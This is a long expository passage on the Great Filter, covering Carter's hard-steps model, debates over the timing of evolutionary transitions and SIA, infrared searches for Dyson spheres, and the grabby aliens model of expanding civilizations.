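Fossils and the chemistry of ancient rocks give rough dates for the main steps that led to us. If we could infer from those dates that the steps were extremely improbable, we would have reason to place most of the Great Filter behind us. Brandon Carter, who helped originate the classic doomsday argument, began this line of reasoning in 1983.

### Carter's coincidence

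Carter compared two lengths of time. Humans appeared when Earth was roughly 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. These figures differ only by a factor of two, although evolution on a planet and fusion in a star seem to have nothing to do with each other. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reconstruct his argument in detail before they challenge it. Carter asked how long evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours, and considered three answers:

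- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth, and Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us so long.
- **About the same as the Sun's lifetime.** Carter thought such a coincidence much less plausible in advance than the other two answers.
- **Much more than the Sun's lifetime.** Most planets then never produce observers, because their stars burn out first. On the few that do, the observers must arrive before the star dies, so they will probably find that their planet's age is comparable to the star's lifetime.

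Carter chose the third answer and concluded that intelligent life is rare. He attributed its rarity to a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable.

### Why the difficulty of a step drops out

Suppose n hard steps must happen in a fixed order during the time T that a planet is habitable. Once the previous step is complete, step i happens at a constant rate λᵢ, so its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ. Because the steps are hard, each expected waiting time is much longer than T, which means every λᵢT is much smaller than one.

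The chance that the steps fall in n particular short intervals is then about λ₁dt₁ × λ₂dt₂ × … × λₙdtₙ. This is the same for every set of dates in the right order. To get the total chance of success, we add it up over all such sets. If the order did not matter, the possible dates would fill a volume of Tⁿ, but only one ordering out of n! is correct. So

chance of finishing within T ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

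The rates determine how many planets succeed but do not favour any particular dates. On the planets that succeed, the dates look like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered from left to right. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and by symmetry every gap has the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last gap is the habitable time that remains after the final step.

For example, suppose a planet has 5.5 billion years to complete two steps, one with an expected wait of 100 billion years and the other 10,000 times as long. Only about 1 planet in 7 million completes both. On those planets, each step takes about 1.8 billion years on average, so nobody could tell from the dates which step was harder.

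### How many hard steps?

The formula gives a quick estimate of n. If the window lasts 5.5 billion years and 1 billion remain, then 5.5/(n + 1) should be about 1, which makes n about 4 or 5. In general, n is roughly the habitable time that has passed divided by the time left.

The estimated number of hard steps therefore depends on how long Earth will stay habitable. In 1983 Carter thought that about 5 billion years remained, so he proposed only one or two hard steps. Climate modellers later found that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life much sooner, perhaps in about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight, with six perhaps the best fit. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that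 Watson found a best fit of four steps in 2008, and that Waltham could not exclude as many as twelve at the 95 percent level. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* assumes that Earth will stay habitable for longer, another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, and concludes that only one or two hard steps fit.

Even if we knew the remaining time exactly, we could infer little about the number of steps, n, from one arrival date. If 4.5 of 5.5 billion years have passed, our arrival date is most probable with five steps. It is only about 27 percent less probable with two or ten steps, and about 55 percent less probable with one.

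The dates of the earlier steps might help us estimate how many steps there were. Carter's six were the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, cells with nuclei by 1.8 billion years ago and perhaps much earlier, sexual reproduction about 1.2 billion years ago, large animals about 0.6 billion years ago, and human civilization. The intervals between the last five range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. This fits the model's prediction that the gaps are similar on average, and Carter counted it as supplementary evidence for six steps. He was more cautious about the match with our arrival date alone, because the model allows so much random scatter. The list of steps is also open to dispute.

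The factor Tⁿ also leads to a prediction about other stars. Red dwarfs, which are small and dim, last about a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth will stay habitable. If their planets were otherwise as suitable as ours, one of them would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times as likely to complete four hard steps. Because we do not orbit a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that something makes such planets worse for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. If astronomers find that planets around red dwarfs are well suited to complex life, supporters of the hard-steps model will struggle to explain why we orbit a star like the Sun.

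### What life's early start is worth

Earth had oceans by 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, and the oldest evidence of life dates from between 4.1 and 3.5 billion years ago. This early start suggests that life starts easily, but the evidence is weaker if the later steps in evolution usually take billions of years. In that case, observers can arise only on planets where life happened to start early, so they would see an early start even if it was a rare accident.

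Brewer and colleagues review past attempts to measure this evidence. In 2002 Lineweaver and Davis found strong support for a high rate of abiogenesis, the origin of life from nonliving matter, but most of that support came from their prior. A uniform prior over rates strongly favours the highest rates, while a uniform prior over waiting times favours the longest waits and therefore low rates.

A log-uniform prior avoids both biases. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) found that, with plausible uninformative priors, life's early start is consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of abiogenesis.

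One of the formulas that Brewer and colleagues discuss shows why. If life starts at a rate of λ per billion years and must start before the present, 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, the probability density for a start after t billion years is

λ exp(−λt) / (1 − exp(−4.5λ)).

With t = 0.5, the best-fitting rate is about two per billion years, which makes the observed date only 3.3 times as probable as an arbitrarily low rate does. A simplified version of a rival formula uses a window longer than 4.5 billion years. If the window is the Sun's full lifetime of 10 billion years, the ratio rises to about 7.

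The rival formula comes from astronomer David Kipping, who is more optimistic about life. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping 2020) compared fast and slow abiogenesis, assuming that intelligence evolves slowly. The early microfossils favoured a fast start by at least 3 to 1, and more ambiguous evidence of even earlier life would raise the odds to 9 to 1.

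A rough calculation with the hard-steps formula gives similar numbers. If life and intelligence are both hard steps, their dates behave like two random points in the window T. The probability density for life starting within the first t years and intelligence appearing at its actual date is 2t/T². If life starts quickly wherever it can, only the date of intelligence is random, and the density is 1/T. Dividing the second density by the first gives T/(2t). With T at 5.3 billion years, the odds for a fast start are about 4 to 1 if life was present 0.7 billion years after the first oceans, 9 to 1 if it was present after 0.3 billion years, and 13 to 1 if it was present after 0.2 billion years.

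Kipping's later paper, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), states a firmer conclusion in its title. That conclusion covers only Earth analogs, and planets like the early Earth might themselves be rare. Odds of around 10 to 1 in favor of rapid abiogenesis count against only one candidate for the early filter, so they strengthen the case for a late filter only slightly.

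### Putting numbers on the later steps

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extended the analysis to four steps at once: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human-like intelligence. They fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate the rates, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

They gave the expected waiting time of each step a log-uniform prior, ranging from about the division time of a bacterium to 10 billion billion years. They corrected for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the chance that all the steps finish before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The next table shows how the dates changed the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing the steps in time.

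| Steps | Chance above 1 in 100: before and after using the dates | Chance above 1 in 10¹² | Chance above 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
| The same, with nuclei | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 5.9% | 84% → 30% |
| All four | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

With all four steps, the analysis gives 89 percent confidence that the chance is at most 1 in 10²⁴. If that is right, the early filter is large enough to explain the empty sky by itself.

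But this pessimistic result depends mostly on the prior. The dates count strongly against very fast rates, because a step with an expected wait of a million years should not have taken a billion, but they do not distinguish between an expected wait of a thousand billion years and one of a billion billion. Probability therefore stays spread over the slow rates as it was in the prior, and a higher upper limit on the expected wait would make the result even more pessimistic. With a limit of 40 billion years in the three-step model, the probability that more than one Earth-like planet in ten produces intelligence in time would be 10 percent.

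Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable, because some steps may require a blind search among an enormous number of combinations. For example, a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10²⁸⁵ possible shapes. Evolved proteins fold within seconds because evolution has selected sequences that fold reliably, but no such selection existed before life began. This is a good reason to take extremely long waits seriously, but it comes from chemistry and gets no support from the dates.

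### Did the steps have to wait for oxygen?

Everything so far assumes that each step could have happened at any time after the one before it. Mills and colleagues argue that many steps could not have happened until Earth changed. If so, humans could have arrived late even though no step was improbable, and Carter was wrong to dismiss the first of his three answers.

Their main example is oxygen. For about the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere contained almost none. Oxygen became a permanent part of the air between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, after bacteria evolved the kind of photosynthesis that releases it. It did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Cells with nuclei probably needed at most 0.4 percent of the present level. People need more than half the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs almost 88 percent.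 The air has therefore been suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent or so of Earth's history.

Mills and colleagues must also explain why some of these steps seem to have happened only once, since biologists often take uniqueness as a sign of improbability. One explanation is that the evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. Plants and algae descend from a complex cell that turned a captured photosynthesizing bacterium into a permanent part of itself. Biologists long believed this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired something very similar from a different bacterium roughly 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know they had existed.

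Another explanation is that the first success prevents a second. The earliest photosynthesizers may have outcompeted newcomers whose chemistry was still inefficient. They also filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Two earlier papers had considered the alternative's central idea. Carter replied that the rise of oxygen may itself have been a hard step, or an immediate consequence of one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which the last two steps were impossible until oxygen levels were high enough. Under this model, the dates fitted fast rates much better, but over 60 percent of the probability still went to rates that produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in 10¹². The test shows that late oxygen does not rule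 out hard steps, but it is not evidence that the steps were hard, because the probability of the very slow rates again comes from the prior.

Hanson replied to the new model in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post he updated in February 2025. He granted that each known step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but thought the overall pattern would then be a remarkable coincidence. The great changes in the history of life are spaced fairly evenly, and the typical interval is close to the habitable time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts that the intervals and the remaining time come from the same distribution.

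The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks. The gaps between the five candidate steps that Mills and colleagues examine average 0.84 billion years, and the shortest is 0.5 to 0.6 billion. If the steps were hard, the shortest of four gaps would be this close to the average only about 2 to 7 percent of the time. The even spacing may reflect how people chose the candidates, since Hanson and Watson had proposed even spacing as a test of whether a step belongs on the list.

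The time remaining is harder to dismiss, because nobody chose it to fit the model. If air suitable for humans appeared 0.4 billion years ago and will last another billion, we arrived less than a third of the way through the period when humans could live here, and the timing of the last stage doesn't require a hard step. This doesn't explain why oxygen rose in time. If oxygen usually takes 20 billion years to reach this level on a planet like Earth, most such planets become uninhabitable first, and observers appear only on the exceptions. The slow rise of oxygen would then be a large early filter. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether Earth changed unusually quickly, unusually slowly or at a typical pace.

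They also say the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model. That is a mistake under the definition used here, because the evidence for the filter is that we see no signs of other civilizations. If the steps behind us were easy, the filter must be somewhere else.

### Steps that a planet can try only once

A filter can also be large without taking any time. *Life Without Hard Steps?* distinguishes four kinds of step:

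- an enabling step, which waits for some outside condition to change
- a delay step, which takes a roughly fixed time
- a try-try step, in which a planet keeps searching for a rare solution at a constant rate
- a try-once step, in which a planet falls into some state and stays there forever, whether or not it is the right one

Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with long expected waits. The nine biological steps in Hanson's 1998 calculation were of this kind, each with a typical expected wait of 30 billion years. He also included two requirements, one at the beginning of the path and one at the end, that a planet or civilization either passes or fails.

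Try-once steps can also occur in the middle of a planet's history. For example, early life might settle on a genetic code that evolution can never replace. If most such codes made complex cells impossible, most planets with life would never have anything more complex than bacteria.

We cannot detect a step like this from the dates of evolutionary events. If a planet's chance of passing it is s, the step multiplies the number of successful planets by s but doesn't delay them, because they pass it at once. The distribution of dates among successful planets is therefore the same whether s is 1 in 2 or 1 in 10¹⁵. The early filter could be 10¹⁵ times larger than anyone would infer from the fossil record.

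Try-once steps matter even more for the late filter. Hanson expects that if humanity expands, it will do so in far less than a million years. A try-try step that takes billions of years on average would hardly ever finish so soon, so he thinks we now face only short delays and try-once steps. A commenter added that a civilization might instead have to keep avoiding some disaster, such as a nuclear war, that is unlikely in any given year.

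Mills and colleagues expect that if there are no hard steps, biological or geological, signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. *Life Without Hard Steps?* draws a consequence they do not discuss, which is that if such planets are themselves common, almost the whole filter would have to lie between our stage and a visible expansion. Someone who finds Mills and colleagues' account of evolution convincing should therefore be more worried about a late filter, even without accepting SIA.

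### Can the dates outweigh SIA?

If λT is 0.1 for a single step, the expected wait is ten times the habitable window. If λT is 10⁻¹⁰, the expected wait is ten billion times the window.

Among planets where the step succeeds, the two rates give almost the same distribution of dates. If λT is 10⁻¹⁰, every date in the window is equally probable. If it is 0.1, early dates are slightly more probable than late ones, but the difference from an even spread is never more than about 5 percent. In a window of 5.5 billion years, the average date is 2.75 billion years into the window in the first case and 2.70 billion in the second, so one date from one planet cannot distinguish the two rates.

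The step happens in time on about 9.5 percent of planets at the first rate and on one planet in ten billion at the second. SIA therefore favours the first rate by nearly a billion to one, and the date can change those odds by at most about 5 percent.

SIA also cancels the correction for the selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues divide by the chance that a planet finishes the steps in time, because a planet that fails has no observers. SIA multiplies by the same chance, because a higher chance means more planets with observers who could be us. This leaves the unconditional probability that a given planet has Earth's dates.

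The next table shows the result for five steps with equal rates, where the last step happens 4.5 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window. The third column compares the probability of the dates at each rate, given success, with their probability if the steps are extremely hard.

| Expected wait per step | Chance that a planet finishes in time | Fit to Earth's dates | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
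| 5.5 × 10¹⁹ years | about 10⁻⁵² | 1 | about 10⁻⁵² |
| 55 billion years | 8 in 100 million | 1.00 | 0.00000008 |
| 5.5 billion years | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 billion years | 73% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 billion years | over 99.99% | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Without SIA, the first three rows fit the dates almost equally well, and the fourth fits nearly as well. We could not tell from the dates whether the five steps make up fifty powers of ten of early filter or less than one. With SIA, the fourth row is much more probable than the others, and the steps took about as long as we should have expected. Most planets like Earth would then produce a civilization at our stage. To explain the empty sky, we would need either a large late filter or a shortage of planets like Earth, and SIA counts against the shortage for the same reason it counts against slow steps.

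The dates limit the effect of SIA because they exclude constant rates much faster than those in the fourth row. But this barely weakens the argument for a late filter, because nearly every suitable planet already produces observers at those rates, and faster steps would add few more.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the effect of SIA in their model and found that it rules out extremely slow rates. They concede that SIA, if correct, could greatly undermine their conclusion, but object that it would equally undermine any other scientific result that implies fewer observers. This is the same problem the presumptuous philosopher raises. The objection is a reason to doubt SIA, but it does not make the dates any more informative for someone who accepts SIA.

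Evidence about how the steps work could constrain their rates in ways that dates cannot. Suppose chemists showed that abiogenesis requires a blind search through 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. That would be a direct reason to reject every high rate, and if scientists were sure enough of it, SIA would have no credible high rate left to favour. Finding an easy route from simple chemicals to a living cell would be equally strong evidence for a high rate. So would finding a second independent origin of life, because a step that happens twice within reach of our instruments is very unlikely to be one that takes ten billion times the life of a planet. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times on Earth, and few biologists now regard multicellularity in general as a hard step. They have found only one origin of life here, so a second would probably have to come from another world.

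## Evidence from the empty sky and the search for life

Surveys for large-scale engineering test whether the sky is empty, and we infer the size of the whole filter from that emptiness. Searches for simple life help us estimate p, and so how much of the filter is early.

### Searches for waste heat

If a civilization builds collectors around a star, they absorb visible light and must eventually give off the same power as heat, mostly in the infrared if they are near room temperature. Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this glow in 1960. Astronomers call such a system a Dyson sphere, although *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that Dyson had in mind a swarm of collectors, not a solid shell. The method works even if nobody is sending signals, but warm dust glows at the same wavelengths.

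Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars in our galaxy and picked out seven with unexplained excess infrared light. All seven are small red stars within about 1,000 light years of Earth, and the excess is between 7 and 17 percent of each star's output. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars look ordinary and show no clear signs of youth, which makes it less likely that the excess comes from the dust that surrounds newly formed stars.

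Most of the Dyson sphere candidates now look like chance alignments with distant galaxies. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed two of them, D and E, with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the infrared light comes from a galaxy almost exactly behind each star. The WISE satellite, which supplied the original infrared data, could not separate star from galaxy. Radio observations had already revealed a dusty galaxy behind candidate G, and *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) finds that B and C probably have the same explanation. It finds no sign of the galaxy that Webb detected behind D, so passing such a check does not rule out a chance alignment.

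The original search underestimated the number of these alignments because of a selection effect. Suazo and colleagues estimated that about 1 star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy close behind it. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three alignments. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 alignments, an overestimate because other checks would have removed some of them.

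### What the galaxy surveys exclude

A civilization that spreads between stars should affect its whole galaxy. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) estimate that even slow settlers would cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. That is short compared with a galaxy's age, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled.

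An earlier paper in the same series, by Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), covers about 100,000 galaxies. None of them turns more than 85 percent of its starlight into infrared heat, and only 50 are bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than 50 percent. Natural dust could account for those 50. *Extragalactic SETI* (2015) looks instead for disk galaxies that are too dim for their rotation speed. It concludes that at most about 3 percent of nearby disk galaxies host a civilization that runs on most of its galaxy's starlight.

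Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies, but could detect much smaller civilizations. They modelled the light from each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, and checked whether adding waste heat improved the fit. To test the method, they added artificial signals to the data and tried to recover them. They could detect a civilization using 4 to 5 percent of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but needed about 20 percent in a spiral galaxy that was still forming stars. They found none, and inferred with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies host a civilization using a quarter of the starlight.

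*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) reports upper limits on waste heat of 1.7 to 2.9 percent of starlight, based on about 20,000 galaxies. Curtis and colleagues object that the calculation assumes every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way, so the limits are not measurements of individual galaxies. The analysis also leaves out galaxies whose infrared colours resemble those of a bright central black hole, and a galaxy settled by a civilization could have the same colours.

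Colder waste heat is harder to rule out. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, searched a catalogue of microwave sources for galaxies completely enclosed by a screen barely warmer than empty space, and found none. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the search covered roughly three million galaxies. *Slysh haloes* (2026) points out a gap between the temperatures covered by this search and by the infrared ones. Civilizations that want to get the most computation from limited energy might run their machines at these intermediate temperatures, and would then be brightest at submillimetre wavelengths.

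These results bear on the value of N. If each of Griffith and colleagues' 100,000 galaxies has about 10¹¹ stars, their survey covers 10¹⁶ stars. On its own, it supports a total filter of about sixteen powers of ten, and only for civilizations that use nearly all of a galaxy's light. The figure of 10²⁰ also assumes that we would have noticed expansions in far more galaxies than anyone has checked for waste heat. With a total of sixteen powers, SIA favours an even split between early and late filters over a late filter of one power by ten million to one. That would raise Grace's prior of one in a billion to only about 1 percent.

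The surveys cannot detect quiet civilizations. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in a neighbouring galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud, who uses their method on the Sun's surroundings. Even if each of the roughly thousand stars in view had a civilization like ours, the combined waste heat would be about 10¹⁷ times too faint to detect. The surveys are therefore compatible with a galaxy full of civilizations at our stage.

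### Why silence alone says little about the future

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that people who infer from the absence of expanding civilizations that something stops civilizations like ours are treating guesses as if they were known values. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the chances of life, of intelligence and of detectable technology, and how long a detectable civilization lasts.

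Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the problem with a simplified example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If you use the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies are empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

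They then applied this idea to the real equation. When they drew each factor at random from published estimates, they found a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the figures rose to 52 and 38 percent. Most of the difference comes from their estimate of how often life originates, which they centred on one origin per habitable planet but gave a standard deviation of fifty powers of ten.

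All these figures describe what we should expect before looking at the sky. The next table shows how several observations change the second set.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median chance that life starts on a habitable planet | Median lifetime of a detectable civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million years |
| No civilization at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
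| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy-wide civilization in Griffith and colleagues' survey | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million years |

The fourth row assumes a 50 percent chance that galaxy-wide civilizations are possible and, if they are, a 1 percent chance that any given civilization becomes one.

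The strongest observation lowers the median chance of life by 37 powers of ten but leaves the median lifetime of civilizations unchanged. Learning that a product of several factors is small mostly lowers the estimate of the factor you knew least about. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore treat the silence as only very weak evidence of a late filter.

This conclusion depends on how they describe the future. They put the chance that an intelligent species becomes detectable between 1 in 100 and 1, so it can add at most two powers of ten to the filter. They acknowledge that the result could change if that chance were radically uncertain, or if the past steps were uncertain by less than about seven powers of ten.

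### How SIA removes this explanation

SIA greatly reduces the uncertainty about the past steps. If we repeat the nine-factor example but weight each draw by the number of civilizations it predicts, the chance that the galaxy is otherwise empty falls from 21 percent to about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,200. This is because the draws in which an empty galaxy is likely predict very few civilizations and so get little weight.

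The effect on the full model is much larger. SIA counts the civilizations that reach our stage, so we can leave out the last two factors, which determine whether they become detectable and for how long. The probability that we are alone in the observable universe then falls from 38 percent to less than one in a billion. The chance that life starts on fewer than 1 in 1,000 habitable planets drops below 1 in 100,000. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the origin of life spans about three powers of ten, well under the seven that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord needed.

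This result does not yet take the empty sky into account. Someone who expects many civilizations must then explain why we see none. If they allow q to be extremely small, they reach Grace's conclusion. If they keep the narrow range for the future factors, they must accept that life is rare, though SIA still favours life being no rarer than is needed to explain the empty sky.

### When finding life would be bad news

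In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that probes would find no trace of life on Mars. A second independent origin of life in one solar system would mean life is probably common throughout the galaxy, so more of the filter would have to lie in later steps, including those ahead of us. He thought complex fossils would be worse news than simple ones because they would rule out more of the early steps.

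Life on Mars would be good evidence about how often life begins only if it started independently of life on Earth. The two might share an ancestor, because meteorites have carried rock from Mars to Earth and microbes might have travelled the same way.

Hanson, who had made the same point in 1998, extended it in a 2021 post, *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*. Anything we find at an earlier stage shows that the steps up to that stage are easier than we might have thought. The ruins of a civilization like ours would be especially alarming. A huge expanding civilization would be the exception, because it would show that life can get through every step.

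Verendel and Häggström tested this reasoning by splitting p into r, the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilization at our stage. They found that the effect of discovering life elsewhere on the expected value of q depends on the prior.

They first treated r, s and q as independent and gave each a uniform prior between 0 and 1. With 10²⁰ planets, their formula gives an expected q of about 4 percent given the empty sky. Discovering simple life on one planet would lower it to about 2 percent, and discovering a civilization at our stage would lower it to about 1 in 10¹⁷. Either discovery is also bad news under a log-uniform prior.

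Their third prior reverses the result. Some universes might be generally good at producing complexity and others generally bad. This prior is the extreme case, in which r, s and q are always equal, so finding simple life is evidence that all three are larger than we thought. With 10²⁰ planets and a log-uniform prior, the discovery raises the expected q about 120-fold, but only from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million, because the product of the three must still be tiny to explain the empty sky. Verendel and Häggström consider this prior too extreme to be a very good choice, but it shows that Bostrom's argument works only if the difficulty of the past steps is at least partly independent of that of the future ones.

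Two recent claims show how far astronomers are from such a discovery. In September 2025, NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found a potential biosignature in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. The rock contains organic carbon and spots of minerals that microbes often produce on Earth, but chemistry without life might also explain them. The rover's sample of the rock is still on Mars. In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mostly from living things, on the planet K2-18b. Other teams reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant evidence of the gas. Neither claim is strong enough to justify a large change in estimates of the late filter.

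### The same discovery with and without SIA

Someone who accepts SIA already expects life to be common, so a confirmed discovery of life should usually surprise them less. For example, suppose that with an early filter, life starts on 1 suitable planet in 1,000. With a late filter, it starts on every suitable planet, but civilizations at our stage are 1,000 times less likely to expand. If everything else is the same, we should expect the same empty sky in both cases.

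Suppose a probe now examines one suitable planet and finds life that began independently. This discovery is 1,000 times as likely if the filter is late, so it multiplies the odds of a late filter by 1,000. If you accept SIA, your own existence has already multiplied those odds by 1,000. The table shows the chance of a late filter before and after the discovery.

| Prior chance of a late filter | Without SIA | With SIA |
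|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% → 99.9% | 99.9% → 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1% → 91% | 91% → 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% → 1% | 1% → 91% |

Under SIA, you treat Earth as a planet that could have been lifeless and turned out not to be, so the probe's discovery is the second result of this kind. In the first two rows, the first result has already caused most of the change in probability. But in the last row, someone who began with a tiny prior changes their mind more if they accept SIA, because the first result has already made them unsure enough for the discovery to matter.

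The difference is clearer if the early filter might also come after simple life. Suppose the thousandfold filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, between simple life and civilization, or ahead of us. Finding microbes nearly rules out the first possibility but doesn't distinguish between the other two. This raises the chance of a late filter from 33 to 50 percent without SIA, and from 99.8 to 99.9 percent with it.

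Finding no life could push an SIA supporter the other way, but only slowly. Each sterile planet halves the odds of the hypothesis that life starts on half of all suitable planets, relative to the hypothesis that life is extremely rare. Thirty sterile planets would cancel a billion-to-one preference for the first hypothesis. The supporter could then switch to the hypothesis that life starts on 1 planet in 1,000. Thirty sterile planets hardly count against that rate, and SIA still strongly favours it over 1 in a billion. Astronomers would have to examine several thousand planets to exclude it too, and about ten times as many for each further factor of ten in the early filter.

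## Models of expanding civilizations

An expanding civilization becomes visible and takes over places where other civilizations could later have arisen. If its settlers travel at close to the speed of light, people at our stage would see them only shortly before they arrived. We could exist only in a region that nobody has claimed yet, so an empty sky may be weaker evidence against such civilizations than it seems.

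### Why fast settlers are hard to see

Suppose a civilization a billion light years away starts to expand at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first light from its expansion reaches us after one billion years and its settlers after two billion, so we could watch it approach for a billion years. At 90 percent of light speed we could watch for about 110 million years, and at 99 percent for only about 10 million.

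Light from an expansion could have reached us by today from a limited set of places and times. If settlers travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, those from a share v³ of these starting points would already be here, because volume grows with the cube of distance. We can see only the expansions that began in the remaining share, 1 − v³, which is 88 percent when v is 0.5, 27 percent when v is 0.9, and 3 percent when v is 0.99.

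For example, suppose v is 0.9 and we should expect three expansions to have begun close enough for their light to have reached us. The chance that none of them has reached Earth is 11 percent. If Earth is still unclaimed, the chance that we see none of them is 44 percent. Someone who takes their own existence for granted will use only the 44 percent, and won't be surprised to see no expansions.

A supporter of SIA has to use both figures, because a region that others have already taken contains no civilization at our stage. Their product is 5 percent at any travel speed. Fast travel therefore weakens the evidence from the empty sky for people who treat their existence as given, but it makes no difference under SIA.

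### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, used this kind of pre-emption to explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If a planet has to complete n hard steps, its chance of success grows as the n-th power of the time available. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so most civilizations should arise in the distant future. If there are six hard steps and planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 percent of civilizations would arise as early as ours. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, the figure would be at most about 11 percent.

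Their explanation is a deadline. If expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise in empty space after that, and our date is ordinary among those that arise in time. They call the civilizations that set the deadline "grabby". In the model, these all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and never disappear unless others displace them. The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fitted each one to a different fact:

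- **The power n**, which determines how steeply the rate of new civilizations rises over time. They estimated it from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, and used 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- **The overall rate at which grabby civilizations appear.** They treated today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilizations begin.
- **The speed of expansion.** Slow civilizations would leave huge patches in our sky, typically much larger than the full Moon. We see none, and speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit that observation badly.

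Hanson and colleagues argue that our date can be used as a sample even if humanity never expands. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging from how things move that you could jump 1.3 metres. You would learn something about the planet's gravity even if you never jumped.

In the model with all three parameters fitted, expanding civilizations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand too, they should meet another expanding civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

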